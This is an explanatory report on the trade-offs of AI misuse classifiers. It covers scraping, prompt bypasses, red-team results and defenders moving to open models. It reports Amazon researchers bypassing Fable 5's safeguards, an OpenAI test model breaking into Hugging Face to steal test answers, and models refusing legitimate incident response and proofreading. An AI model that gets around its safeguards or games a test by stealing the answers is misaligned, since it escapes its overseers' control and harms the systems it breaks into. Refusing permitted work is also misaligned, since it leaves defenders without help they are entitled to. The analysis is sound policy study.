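When another model answers a blocked request, researchers lose only the difference in capability between the two models, and for protein design that difference may be small. Anthropic had two models design small proteins that bind to chosen targets, and outside laboratories tested the results. In 48-hour sessions, 26.7% of the designs from Mythos Preview worked, against 22.6% from Opus 4.8, the model that answered blocked Fable requests at launch. In typical projects the rate is 10% to 15%. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on one difficult target where Mythos Preview failed.

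But if the weaker model is nearly as good, blocking the stronger one also withholds little from an attacker. Anthropic sees the important gap in long projects that aim at new discoveries, where it considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5. The block would then give the most protection in those projects, but also hinder honest researchers the most. In June, Anthropic expected to admit some of these researchers to a less restricted model within weeks. In September, it was still planning to open enrolment "soon", and verified organisations can now apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

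## Web scraping and other automated data collection

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover web scraping, so an agent that only collects web pages should rarely trigger them. A block is more likely if the agent also examines the servers that host the pages. A website may also block the agent, even if the model's developer allows scraping.

An agent can collect web pages by opening each one in a separate step or by writing a short program that downloads thousands of them in one step. If it writes a program, a misuse classifier receives the code and whatever output the agent reads back, but not the downloads themselves.

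### Collectors and their harmful counterparts

Researchers scrape websites to build datasets, and archivists do it to preserve pages that may disappear. Price-comparison services check what shops charge, and reporters search public records for connections. Most of these jobs have a harmful counterpart with much the same steps.

| Legitimate job | Harmful counterpart | What differs | Anthropic's rule for the harmful version |
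|---|---|---|---|
| An archive copies a news site | Someone floods the site with requests until it fails | Speed and purpose | Prohibited use (denial of service) |
| A reporter links public records to find a company's owner | A stalker compiles a file on a former partner | The target and what happens to the file | Banned by the Usage Policy |
| A shopper's agent downloads the shopper's own order history | A thief's agent tries stolen passwords on the same shop | Whose account it is | High-risk dual use |
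| A tester lists a client's public servers | An intruder lists the same servers | The owner's permission | Low-risk dual use |

A scraper that archives a site may differ from one that floods it only in the line of code that sets the pause between requests. Website owners can ask crawlers to wait by adding a "crawl-delay" line to robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. Anthropic gives a delay of one second as an example, which allows at most 86,400 pages a day. Without the pause, 200 copies of the same program making ten requests a second each would send 2,000 requests a second. That could take down a small museum's site, though a large retailer's might cope. A classifier can check the code for a pause, but it can't determine how much traffic the site can handle.

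A reporter and a stalker can be hard to tell apart, because both may open the same pages at the same speed. Anthropic's Usage Policy bans dossiers compiled to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone, so whether a dossier breaks the rule depends on its purpose, which the user can leave out of the prompt.

### Where scraping becomes reconnaissance

Anthropic places scraping outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, along with purchase automation, evading anti-bot systems, and solving captchas. It says that separate classifiers block some of the out-of-scope topics and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't specify which are which. Fraud is also out of scope, so an activity's being on the list doesn't mean that Anthropic approves of it.

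Open-source intelligence means learning about systems or people from public sources. Anthropic counts it and dark-web research as low-risk dual use, like scans of public systems, so these requests often fall inside the safety margin.

An agent can move from scraping to intelligence work while sending a website the same requests. Reading a company's staff page to count employees is scraping, but reading it to find out who runs the company's servers is identifying people for open-source intelligence. Only the user's instructions and the agent's notes show the difference.

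A classifier could distinguish scraping from scanning by checking whether the agent requests pages from a web server or probes a range of machines to identify their software. This catches most scans but misses less direct methods. For example, an agent can find many of a company's servers without contacting the company by searching public logs of website security certificates.

Suppose an insurer wants to price cybersecurity cover for 500 small firms and gives the job to an agent running on a Fable model. For each firm, the agent reads the website to learn what the business does, then lists the firm's public servers and their software versions. Reading the websites is out of scope for the cybersecurity classifiers, while listing the servers is low-risk dual use.

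If each server listing had a 10% chance of triggering the classifier (an invented figure) and the chances were independent, the agent would have an 88% chance of being blocked at least once within the first 20 firms. Opus 4.8 would then normally take over for about an hour. It should allow the server listings, but it would also read the websites.

If the agent does both tasks for one firm at a time, the weaker model may therefore end up reading most of the websites, but Fable can read all 500 if the agent does that before it lists any servers. The insurer could also give the server listings to a subagent, as the chemist could with the toxicity predictions.

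If the classifier blocked a server listing here, that would be a margin block. Blocking an agent from reading a website because server data was already in the context would more likely be a classifier error, since Anthropic didn't build this classifier to stop scraping.

Approval for security work would solve only part of the problem, because the Usage Policy still applies in full to members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. So an approved tester gains no extra permission to profile a client's employees or get around another website's restrictions.

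### What the developers' policies say

Anthropic's Usage Policy bans actions that "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", though it doesn't ban scraping as such. Many websites forbid automated access in their terms, so a literal reading of the clause would rule out a lot of ordinary scraping. But the clause appears in a section on fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices, which suggests that Anthropic had narrower cases in mind.

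This policy's section on surveillance exempts journalism, authorised security research and anonymised analysis, as long as the work doesn't serve a purpose the section prohibits. The clause about other platforms' terms has no such exemption, so a reporter who studies a social network by scraping it against its terms may comply with the surveillance rules and still break the policy.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits "unauthorized data collection" but doesn't specify who must give the authorisation. Its examples mostly concern the people the data describes, such as monitoring individuals online without notice or consent, or profiling them by sensitive characteristics. Collecting supermarket prices resembles none of these. The page also prohibits running multiple accounts to get around a platform's safeguards, which would cover a common way to avoid request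 limits.

Anthropic's own crawlers follow robots.txt and don't try to bypass captchas, but this commitment doesn't cover what customers do with their agents.

OpenAI leaves most of the question of scraping other people's websites to the law and the user. Its *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, last updated in July 2025, forbids illegal use and the infringement of privacy or intellectual property, but its rule against bypassing rate limits and restrictions covers only OpenAI's own services. The *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, contain no rule on scraping and make users responsible for supervising their agents and for what those agents do.

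Google does not appear to have published guidance specifically on scraping by Gemini agents.

### Who stops the agent

A failed collection job can have several causes, and the user can often tell them apart by what comes back.

| What the agent was doing | What probably stopped it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning servers, trying passwords or flooding a site | Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers | A fallback notice, or a response with the stop reason "refusal" |
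| Compiling a file on a private person | The model's own refusal, or a separate classifier that Anthropic hasn't described | An ordinary reply that declines, or a block notice |
| Solving captchas or sending too many requests | The website | Another captcha, an error page or a popup |
| Using a site that bans AI agents | The website's owner | A popup, a closed account or a lawyer's letter |

The second row is partly a guess, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a list of which scraping rules a classifier enforces and which depend on the model's training.

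Websites enforce their own rules regardless of what an agent's developer permits. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Amazon shut out Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a popup saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon objected that the agent didn't identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and scraped account data. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords. For a customer who only wanted to buy something, this was much like a policy block, but no change to Meta's classifiers would have restored access.

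Browsers and bots normally send websites a short identifying label called a user-agent string. Accurate labels make agents easier to block, so developers have a reason to leave them off, and a missing label is therefore weak evidence of malice. For example, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the AI company Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block its shopping agent.

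No published study appears to measure how often AI developers' safeguards block legitimate scraping. Anthropic's figures for cybersecurity blocks don't list collection jobs separately. A researcher could measure the rate by running ordinary collection jobs on test websites that never block anyone, so that the website couldn't be the cause of a block. Repeating each job with a server scan added would show how many blocks the scan caused.

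### Amazon against Perplexity

Developers would find it difficult to avoid these judgements by blocking only illegal scraping, as a dispute over Perplexity's browser, Comet, shows. Comet includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. In October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity that the company had no authorisation to enter Amazon's store or customers' accounts with disguised agents. Amazon sued in November and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

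To win damages under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, found that Amazon would probably fail to show the first of these and vacated the injunction.

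The reasoning depended on how Comet works, as Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains:

1. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests the page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions about what to do next.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and four other organisations pointed out in a brief supporting Perplexity that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. They rejected Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law for the same reason.

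The Ninth Circuit's decision was deliberately narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who published McCarthy's analysis on his blog, asks whether Amazon could now sue users.

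Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin notes that this complaint and the block on Muse both rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

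### Why legality makes a poor label

Developers train classifiers on examples labeled acceptable or unacceptable. If the labels were based on hacking law, a Comet session on Amazon would probably have been labeled unacceptable after the March injunction and acceptable after the August ruling, even though the session itself was the same. If the labels also covered breach of contract, that session might still be unacceptable.

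Whether automated access is lawful can also depend on which computer sends the request. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case that Amazon relied on, the Ninth Circuit held a social media aggregator liable for continuing to use Facebook after the company objected. The judges in the Perplexity case found Power Ventures different because Comet's users reached Amazon from their own machines. A cloud agent that fetches pages from its developer's servers might be treated more like Power Ventures. The text of a tool call may look the same whether the request comes from the user's machine or the developer's server.

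Other legally relevant facts don't appear in the session. The agent may never have opened the website's terms, and nobody can know whether the site will lose $5,000 when the agent requests the first page. The type of data matters too, since a list of prices raises few of the privacy questions that a list of patients does. European data protection law can cover personal details that someone has published, so collecting public profiles might be lawful in one country and not in another. Anthropic's Usage Policy refers to the law in the user's jurisdiction, but the user, the website and the people in the data may be in three different countries.

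Requiring the owner's permission, as is done for penetration testing, doesn't work well for scraping either. Penetration testers can show written permission from the system's owner, but researchers and price-comparison services rarely ask each website, and an owner with something to hide would refuse a reporter. Comet had the account holder's consent but not the website owner's. A classifier that required the owner's consent would block most legitimate scraping.

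A developer can instead label signs that appear in the session, such as logins to many different accounts, code that sends requests without a pause, or a search for a private person's home address. These signs are more closely related to harm than a website's terms are, and they don't change with each court ruling. They would still produce false positives, because a company testing its own site under heavy load also sends requests without a pause, and a lawyer's assistant may need a home address to deliver court papers.

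## How much misuse the blocking prevents

A block prevents misuse only if it stops harm that an attacker would have caused with the guarded model and can't cause with another tool. If a blocked thief steals the same data an hour later with a different model, the block has bought one hour. As a rough formula:

prevented harm = attempts × share stopped × uplift × harm per successful attack

An attempt is an attack that someone would try with the model if it had no safeguards. Attempts include attacks the developer never sees because the people who would have tried them expect to be blocked and stay away. An attacker who sends 200 flagged requests during one break-in has made one attempt.

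The share stopped is the fraction of those attempts in which the safeguards keep the attacker from getting the model's help. Uplift here means the increase in the attacker's chance of success from using the model instead of the next best available tool. The last factor is the average damage from a successful attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people try to use a model for 1,000 attacks a year and its safeguards block 95% of them. Blocked attackers switch to the next best tool. An attack succeeds 30% of the time with the model and 20% of the time with the other tool, and each success costs the victim $100,000. Blocking then prevents 95 successful attacks and $9.5 million of damage a year. A developer that ignored the other tool would claim 285 attacks and $28.5 million. If the other tool also succeeded 30% of the time, blocking would not reduce the number of successful attacks.

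The uplift a model provides falls as other tools improve. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. On Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, a technique that made a model reveal Log4Shell before any other tool could find it would be serious, but the same technique would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A block can therefore stop being useful while it continues to produce false positives.

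### The share stopped

Most of the public evidence concerns the share of misuse that blocking stops. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it ran the model on offensive security tasks with the classifiers set to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The model made no progress. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards, so this result applies only to attackers who ask openly.

An outside partner that Anthropic doesn't name sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of the harmful requests, even when the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence that the model doesn't help attackers who copy a jailbreak from the internet and try it once.

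Patient attackers are harder to stop. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. Professional testers found none on long agent tasks either, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief initial period. A thousand hours is modest for organised crime, since ten people working full time would reach it in two and a half weeks. Anthropic expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and aims to make the search slow and expensive enough that it can catch the attacker first.

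For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the classifiers flagged essentially every example in its own collection of harmful exchanges. It also hired three outside companies to attack the safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
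| Gray Swan | An automated attacker with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two questions, both dual-use |

Gray Swan's result of zero out of 100 harmful questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The larger uncertainty is whether the tests resemble real attacks, because the testers chose the tasks and real attackers may want something else. Most tasks in Anthropic's automated test of Fable 5 at launch were simple and unlike real attacks.

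Part of Fable 5's strong performance on these tests came from blocking whole kinds of work. A classifier that blocked every mention of computers would also pass them all, so the results are hard to judge without a false-positive rate measured on the same system.

### What Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 shows how little misuse a successful block can prevent when uplift is low. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government responded by temporarily restricting access to the model.

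Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the flaws the company had seen as minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. Later that month, Anthropic published a fuller comparison, which found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

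If that comparison is right, the uplift was close to zero, so even a perfect block would have prevented almost nothing. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, a burden on programmers that brings very little direct benefit.

Anthropic made this comparison while it was trying to get its models back on the market, so it had an interest in the result. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and models that find the same easy flaws can still differ greatly on hard ones.

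Blocking requests that would give an attacker little help can also have an indirect benefit. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks are narrow and get an attacker only as far as the safety margin, the buffer of blocked requests around the dangerous ones. This is a reasonable argument for having some margin, but it doesn't establish how wide the margin should be.

Pogorelec reports that Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as strong as Fable 5.1's, despite the 55% drop in blocks. If Anthropic is right, more than half of the old blocks prevented little or no misuse. They could have been errors, or margin blocks that a better classifier made unnecessary.

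### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Blocking exploit development probably prevents more misuse than blocking the search for flaws. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on both skills with safeguards off. In its OSS-Fuzz test, a model gets about 830 starting points in open-source projects and must find a flaw and begin to exploit it. In the Firefox test, the model gets known crashes in an old version of the browser and must turn one into a working exploit.

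| Result | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: trials in which the model found a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: times the model took control of the program's execution | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 trials | 245 | 221 | 131 |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws, so withholding Mythos 5.1 from someone who has Opus 5 barely affects their chances of finding one. The models differ much more at exploiting flaws. On Firefox, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52%.

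An attacker's uplift is the improvement over the strongest model that will actually help them. Anthropic's comparison doesn't include such a model, because Opus 5 has nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, so the difference between the two doesn't measure that uplift. Saebo and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, completed about 60% of the risky requests in their benchmark. Those requests concerned known vulnerabilities, so the uplift from a stronger model may be modest for known flaws and much larger for new ones. The Firefox test also left out the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would have to escape.

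Uplift can also come from speed. The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, describes an experiment in which Mythos Preview received only a published Linux flaw and its patch. The model built working exploits in under a day each, for at most a few thousand dollars in computing costs. A skilled person might eventually write the same exploit, but by then more potential victims would have installed the patch.

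Anthropic argues that the public Fable 5.1 model offers attackers nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 already does, because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. This holds as long as the classifier catches the request, and any further protection has to come from Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

### Which tools attackers use

In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, attackers used Anthropic's model to run AI agents that mapped the targets' systems, exploited vulnerabilities, moved through the networks and analysed what they found, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*. At least one capable group therefore preferred a commercial model to the alternatives available at the time.

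Blocking may prevent the most misuse among people with little skill. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's first year of threat reports, says the company found evidence that AI let unsophisticated attackers work at the technical level of far more capable ones. But Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models. The firm warns that the most skilled attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understates what they do.

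The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on security and helps them respond to attacks, has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers use agent frameworks, which security professionals originally built for red teaming, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The most prominent framework is Artex, which the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use.

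According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new. The frameworks help because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals.

A classifier on a commercial model can't stop an attack that runs on an open model. Requests made through resold access still go through the developer's servers, where the classifier checks them unless the account has an exemption. The reseller hides the buyer's identity, which makes bans and identity checks less effective. The market for resold access suggests that some attackers want commercial models enough to pay for them despite the safeguards. The NCSC's account doesn't give the share of attackers who use each route or name the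 models that resellers offer.

The rise in attacks shows that many attackers can get by without a frontier model's full help, at least against organisations that neglect basic security. It doesn't prove that blocking has failed, because without the classifiers the same attackers might have used stronger models and done more damage.

### Whether blocked attackers simply go elsewhere

Many critics of guardrails argue that determined attackers will find another tool, so the blocks mostly inconvenience honest users. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* similarly predicts that, in the long term, guardrails at the big AI companies will stop working because people will be able to get harmful advice from smaller, cheaper open-source models, including ones that run on their own computers.

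This argument is strong where the other tool is just as good, as in the Amazon case. It is weaker for the hardest tasks, where an attacker who switches also loses capability. Those tasks matter more as the best models improve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models recently solved the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, although nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find. While only a few models can do such work, and those models have classifiers, blocking it denies attackers a valuable capability. The Hacker News expects other companies to release similarly capable models, some without comparable classifiers, which would reduce the benefit of blocking.

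Switching also takes time and money. An attacker has to find a model that will help, set it up and learn its weaknesses, and a reseller may take the money and disappear. A few years ago this might have discouraged many people. Ready-made frameworks and cheap open models have since made switching easier, so it is probably now a minor obstacle to ordinary network attacks.

Detection is a better reason to think blocking may be useful. Anthropic could disrupt GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's model, whereas nobody monitors an open-weight model on an attacker's own hardware. If an attacker stays on a commercial model, the developer can search the logs, close the account, and warn the victims.

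But strict blocking can also drive a capable attacker to an unmonitored model, and the developer then loses the chance to see what that attacker does next. The formula leaves out this loss. The developer could instead watch the attacker without blocking, but the model would then keep helping the attacker until somebody intervened. Victims may still notice an attack that uses an unmonitored model. The NCSC finds that current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may be stealthier.

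Even if determined attackers go elsewhere when blocked, less determined ones may not. The Schneier essay suggests they are worth worrying about because a model can supply a dangerous skill without the years of training it used to require. That training usually instilled professional ethics as well, which is why murderous doctors are rare. Unskilled people are also the ones a classifier stops most easily, because they tend to ask openly or copy a known trick.

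The next table shows, with invented numbers, how the two groups can contribute to the total. In this example, half of the blocked unskilled attackers give up and the rest succeed 3% of the time with another tool, so the average success rate for the whole group is 1.5%.

| | Unskilled attackers | Skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 900 | 100 |
| Share stopped | 95% | 50% |
| Chance of success with the guarded model | 5% | 30% |
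| Average chance of success after a block | 1.5% | 25% |
| Successful attacks prevented | About 30 | 2.5 |
| Harm per successful attack | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Harm prevented | About $1.5 million | $25 million |

Skilled attackers account for most of the prevented harm, even though most of the prevented attacks come from unskilled people. The safeguards stop only half of the skilled attackers, and nearly all of those stopped go elsewhere. The result depends heavily on a five-point difference in success rates that no public data can confirm, and it would reverse if skilled attackers lost nothing by switching. The example also shows why a single average for each factor can mislead. The safeguards stop 90.5% of all 1,000 attempts, but only 50% of those by skilled attackers, who do the most damage.

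### Data that would measure prevention

No published study appears to measure how many attacks the blocking has prevented. Robustness tests measure the share of attacks stopped, and comparisons between models give rough estimates of how much a model helps attackers with some tasks. But there is no public count of attempted attacks, and no systematic public account of what attackers do after being blocked.

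Developers could supply some of the evidence on how much misuse the blocking prevents. Anthropic, for example, could have people review a random sample of blocked sessions, estimate how many were malicious, and group them by attacker so that repeated requests didn't inflate the count. It could also report what happened next on those accounts. These records would show whether an attacker quit at once or rephrased the request for an hour before leaving, but not whether the attacker later succeeded with another tool.

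Investigators of real break-ins are better placed to find out how often blocked attackers go on to attack with something else. Agent frameworks may leave records of which model they used, and police sometimes seize attackers' computers. If investigators routinely recorded the model, and developers checked whether they had previously blocked the same person, researchers could count these attackers. Attackers who gave up would be missing from the count, so researchers would need to compare it with the number originally blocked.

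Measuring uplift requires controlled trials. Researchers could give people of similar skill either an unguarded frontier model or the best freely available model, and have them attack the same isolated test network. The trial would need separate groups of novices and experts, and researchers would have to repeat it whenever a stronger open-weight model appeared.

The value of the safety margin may be the easiest part to measure. Anthropic could run Fable 5.1's classifier on stored traffic from Fable 5.2, identify the requests that only the older classifier would have blocked, and have experts check how many contributed to an attack. Real attempts at biological weapons are too rare to count this way, so estimates of prevented harm would still depend on trials and expert judgement.

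## Blocked users who move to less guarded models

Honest users can switch models after a block just as attackers can, and some critics argue that this makes excessive blocking dangerous as well as inconvenient. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in and found that commercial models would not examine the evidence.

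### The Hugging Face investigation

An AI agent entered part of Hugging Face's production systems and reached internal datasets and credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), responders had to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. They also had to extract indicators of compromise, which are traces that help defenders recognise the same intruder elsewhere.

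The responders had a lot to read. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need about 290 hours. The agent had also split up and encrypted many of its payloads, so the responders had to decipher them before working out what they did.

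The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and command-and-control data. The disclosure doesn't name the models, but TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable and reports that they "largely refused". Anthropic's July rules for Fable 5 listed log analysis and incident response as benign, so any blocks on that model were probably classifier errors or margin blocks. But the evidence was full of material that Anthropic prohibits people from creating, which makes this a hard case for a classifier that judges the whole context.

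Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI). GLM-5.2 agents went through the full log, and the team used the model to decipher most of the encrypted payloads. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

That comparison is with the usual way of investigating, so it doesn't show how much time the team lost to the blocks. In *The safety penalty*, a blog post from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, Bianco (2026) says the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay. The team must have lost at least the time it spent on refused requests, but it hasn't published a figure.

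Hugging Face hasn't published the financial cost either. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, or about 380 if compressed to half a byte, before it processes any text. Hugging Face had suitable hardware and staff who knew how to run such models. Many companies would have to rent the machines and learn to use them during the attack.

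Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, both to keep such data in-house and to avoid being locked out by safeguards. It might therefore choose an open-weight model next time even if the commercial models' safeguards didn't block its requests.

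The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that the company had been testing for hacking ability without its production classifiers (OpenAI, 2026). The models broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face had already started its forensic work using open models when the two companies' teams made contact, and OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. So Hugging Face qualified for looser limits but didn't have them when it began the forensic work.

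Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this story, since its business depends on open models. Its disclosure is restrained and describes the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, went further in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), arguing that open source is the fastest way to give all defenders the capabilities that attackers have.

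### Who left and who stayed

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes a smaller case. Ng's team wanted a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent Ng had helped create. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible lines of attack and then refused to continue. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, running both in OpenWorker itself. The letter also promotes OpenWorker, so Ng had a reason to tell the story. Anthropic has since started allowing vulnerability searches in source code, so the same request might now succeed on a newer Fable model.

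Some researchers blame blocking for similar moves. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) cites Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat. He says inconsistent answers and limits that change almost daily, even inside the programmes for verified users, push serious researchers towards models they can run locally, such as GLM.

In the same article, Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the vulnerability-research company CrowdFense, gave a different reason for using local models. He finds the verification programmes patronising, but his team still uses frontier models for reverse engineering. It prefers local models for finding flaws and writing exploits because it doesn't want a sensitive flaw to leak through a cloud service or end up in training data, so removing every safeguard wouldn't bring that work back to frontier models.

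Other blocked users move to an older model from the same developer. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told SC Media (*Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*) that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block the analysis of exploit code. Anthropic can still see this work and apply its older safeguards to it. But Krell gives up the improvements in newer models, and he can use Opus 4.6 only until Anthropic retires it.

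In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Fable 5 would not proofread the article and passed the job to a weaker model. This block probably did little harm, since a weaker model can proofread.

| What the blocked user did | Example | Can the original developer still see the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Got a weaker model from the same developer | Willison | Yes |
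| Stayed on an older model | Krell | Yes |
| Joined a trusted-access programme | Hugging Face, after the attack | Yes, for work on that developer's models |
| Ran an open-weight model in-house | Hugging Face, during the investigation | No |

### Products that change models after a refusal

Security companies are building model switching into their products. The Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 vendors founded in July, has proposed a common design for security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. According to TechTarget, the design keeps the security data and the rules about who may do what in a layer separate from the AI models. If one model declines a task, the product can then pass it to another without rebuilding anything else.

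Suppose each of three models refuses 20% of an investigation's requests (an invented figure). If the refusals were independent, all three would refuse only 0.8% of the requests. Real refusals overlap, since exploit code that triggers one classifier will often trigger the next. ExtraHop, a threat-detection company, found in a laboratory exercise that many models refused to investigate the exploitation of a Windows flaw, although they refused at different points. Adding an open-weight model that rarely refuses leaves few requests that every model refuses.

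A product that automatically reroutes refused requests to other models is only as restrictive as its most permissive model, because a request succeeds if any model accepts it. Analysts who see a refusal might apply for access or report the mistake, but the product may reroute their task without telling them.

The vendors have other reasons to use several models. TechTarget cites research by Palo Alto Networks in which no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in complex test environments, and the models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. A company that wanted to catch more flaws would combine models even if none of them ever refused a request. Vendors also gain bargaining power when they can replace a supplier, and they use the feature to sell their products. The growth of multi-model products is therefore weak evidence of how many users have left because they were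 blocked.

Attackers have also begun to cause false positives on purpose. Markovic (2026) reports in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that the security company ESET found attackers had planted text in malware to trigger AI safeguards and stop analysis of the malware.

### The case for a backup under one's own control

Bianco uses the term "safety penalty" for the time that defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public interrupt security work. After each refusal, the analyst has to do the task by hand, and during an attack the analyst can't recover the lost time. According to Bianco, this was a reasonable trade-off a few months earlier, when frontier models were far ahead of the alternatives. Since then the safeguards have become stricter and open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders now face more restrictions and gain less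 from using frontier models.

Bianco's remedy is "operational sovereignty", in which an organisation, not its AI supplier, has the final say over what its AI may do. This differs from data sovereignty, which concerns where data is stored and how it is treated. Under this approach, an organisation measures how often its models refuse and uses the results to plan. It can then keep a backup model for refused tasks, or choose a main model that doesn't refuse them.

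Measuring refusals is good advice whatever the organisation decides afterwards. A team has little reason to buy servers over three refusals a month on minor tasks, but it needs an alternative if its malware analysis fails every day. Cisco sells security products, so it stands to gain when customers worry about refusals, but the advice in its blog post doesn't depend on buying anything from Cisco.

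The case for a backup depends on how good the open model is. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. It cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. These results support Bianco's argument for those tasks, but stronger models released since may have widened the gap again.

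A backup could also become unavailable. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. Under a ban, an organisation that had already downloaded the weights might no longer be allowed to use them.

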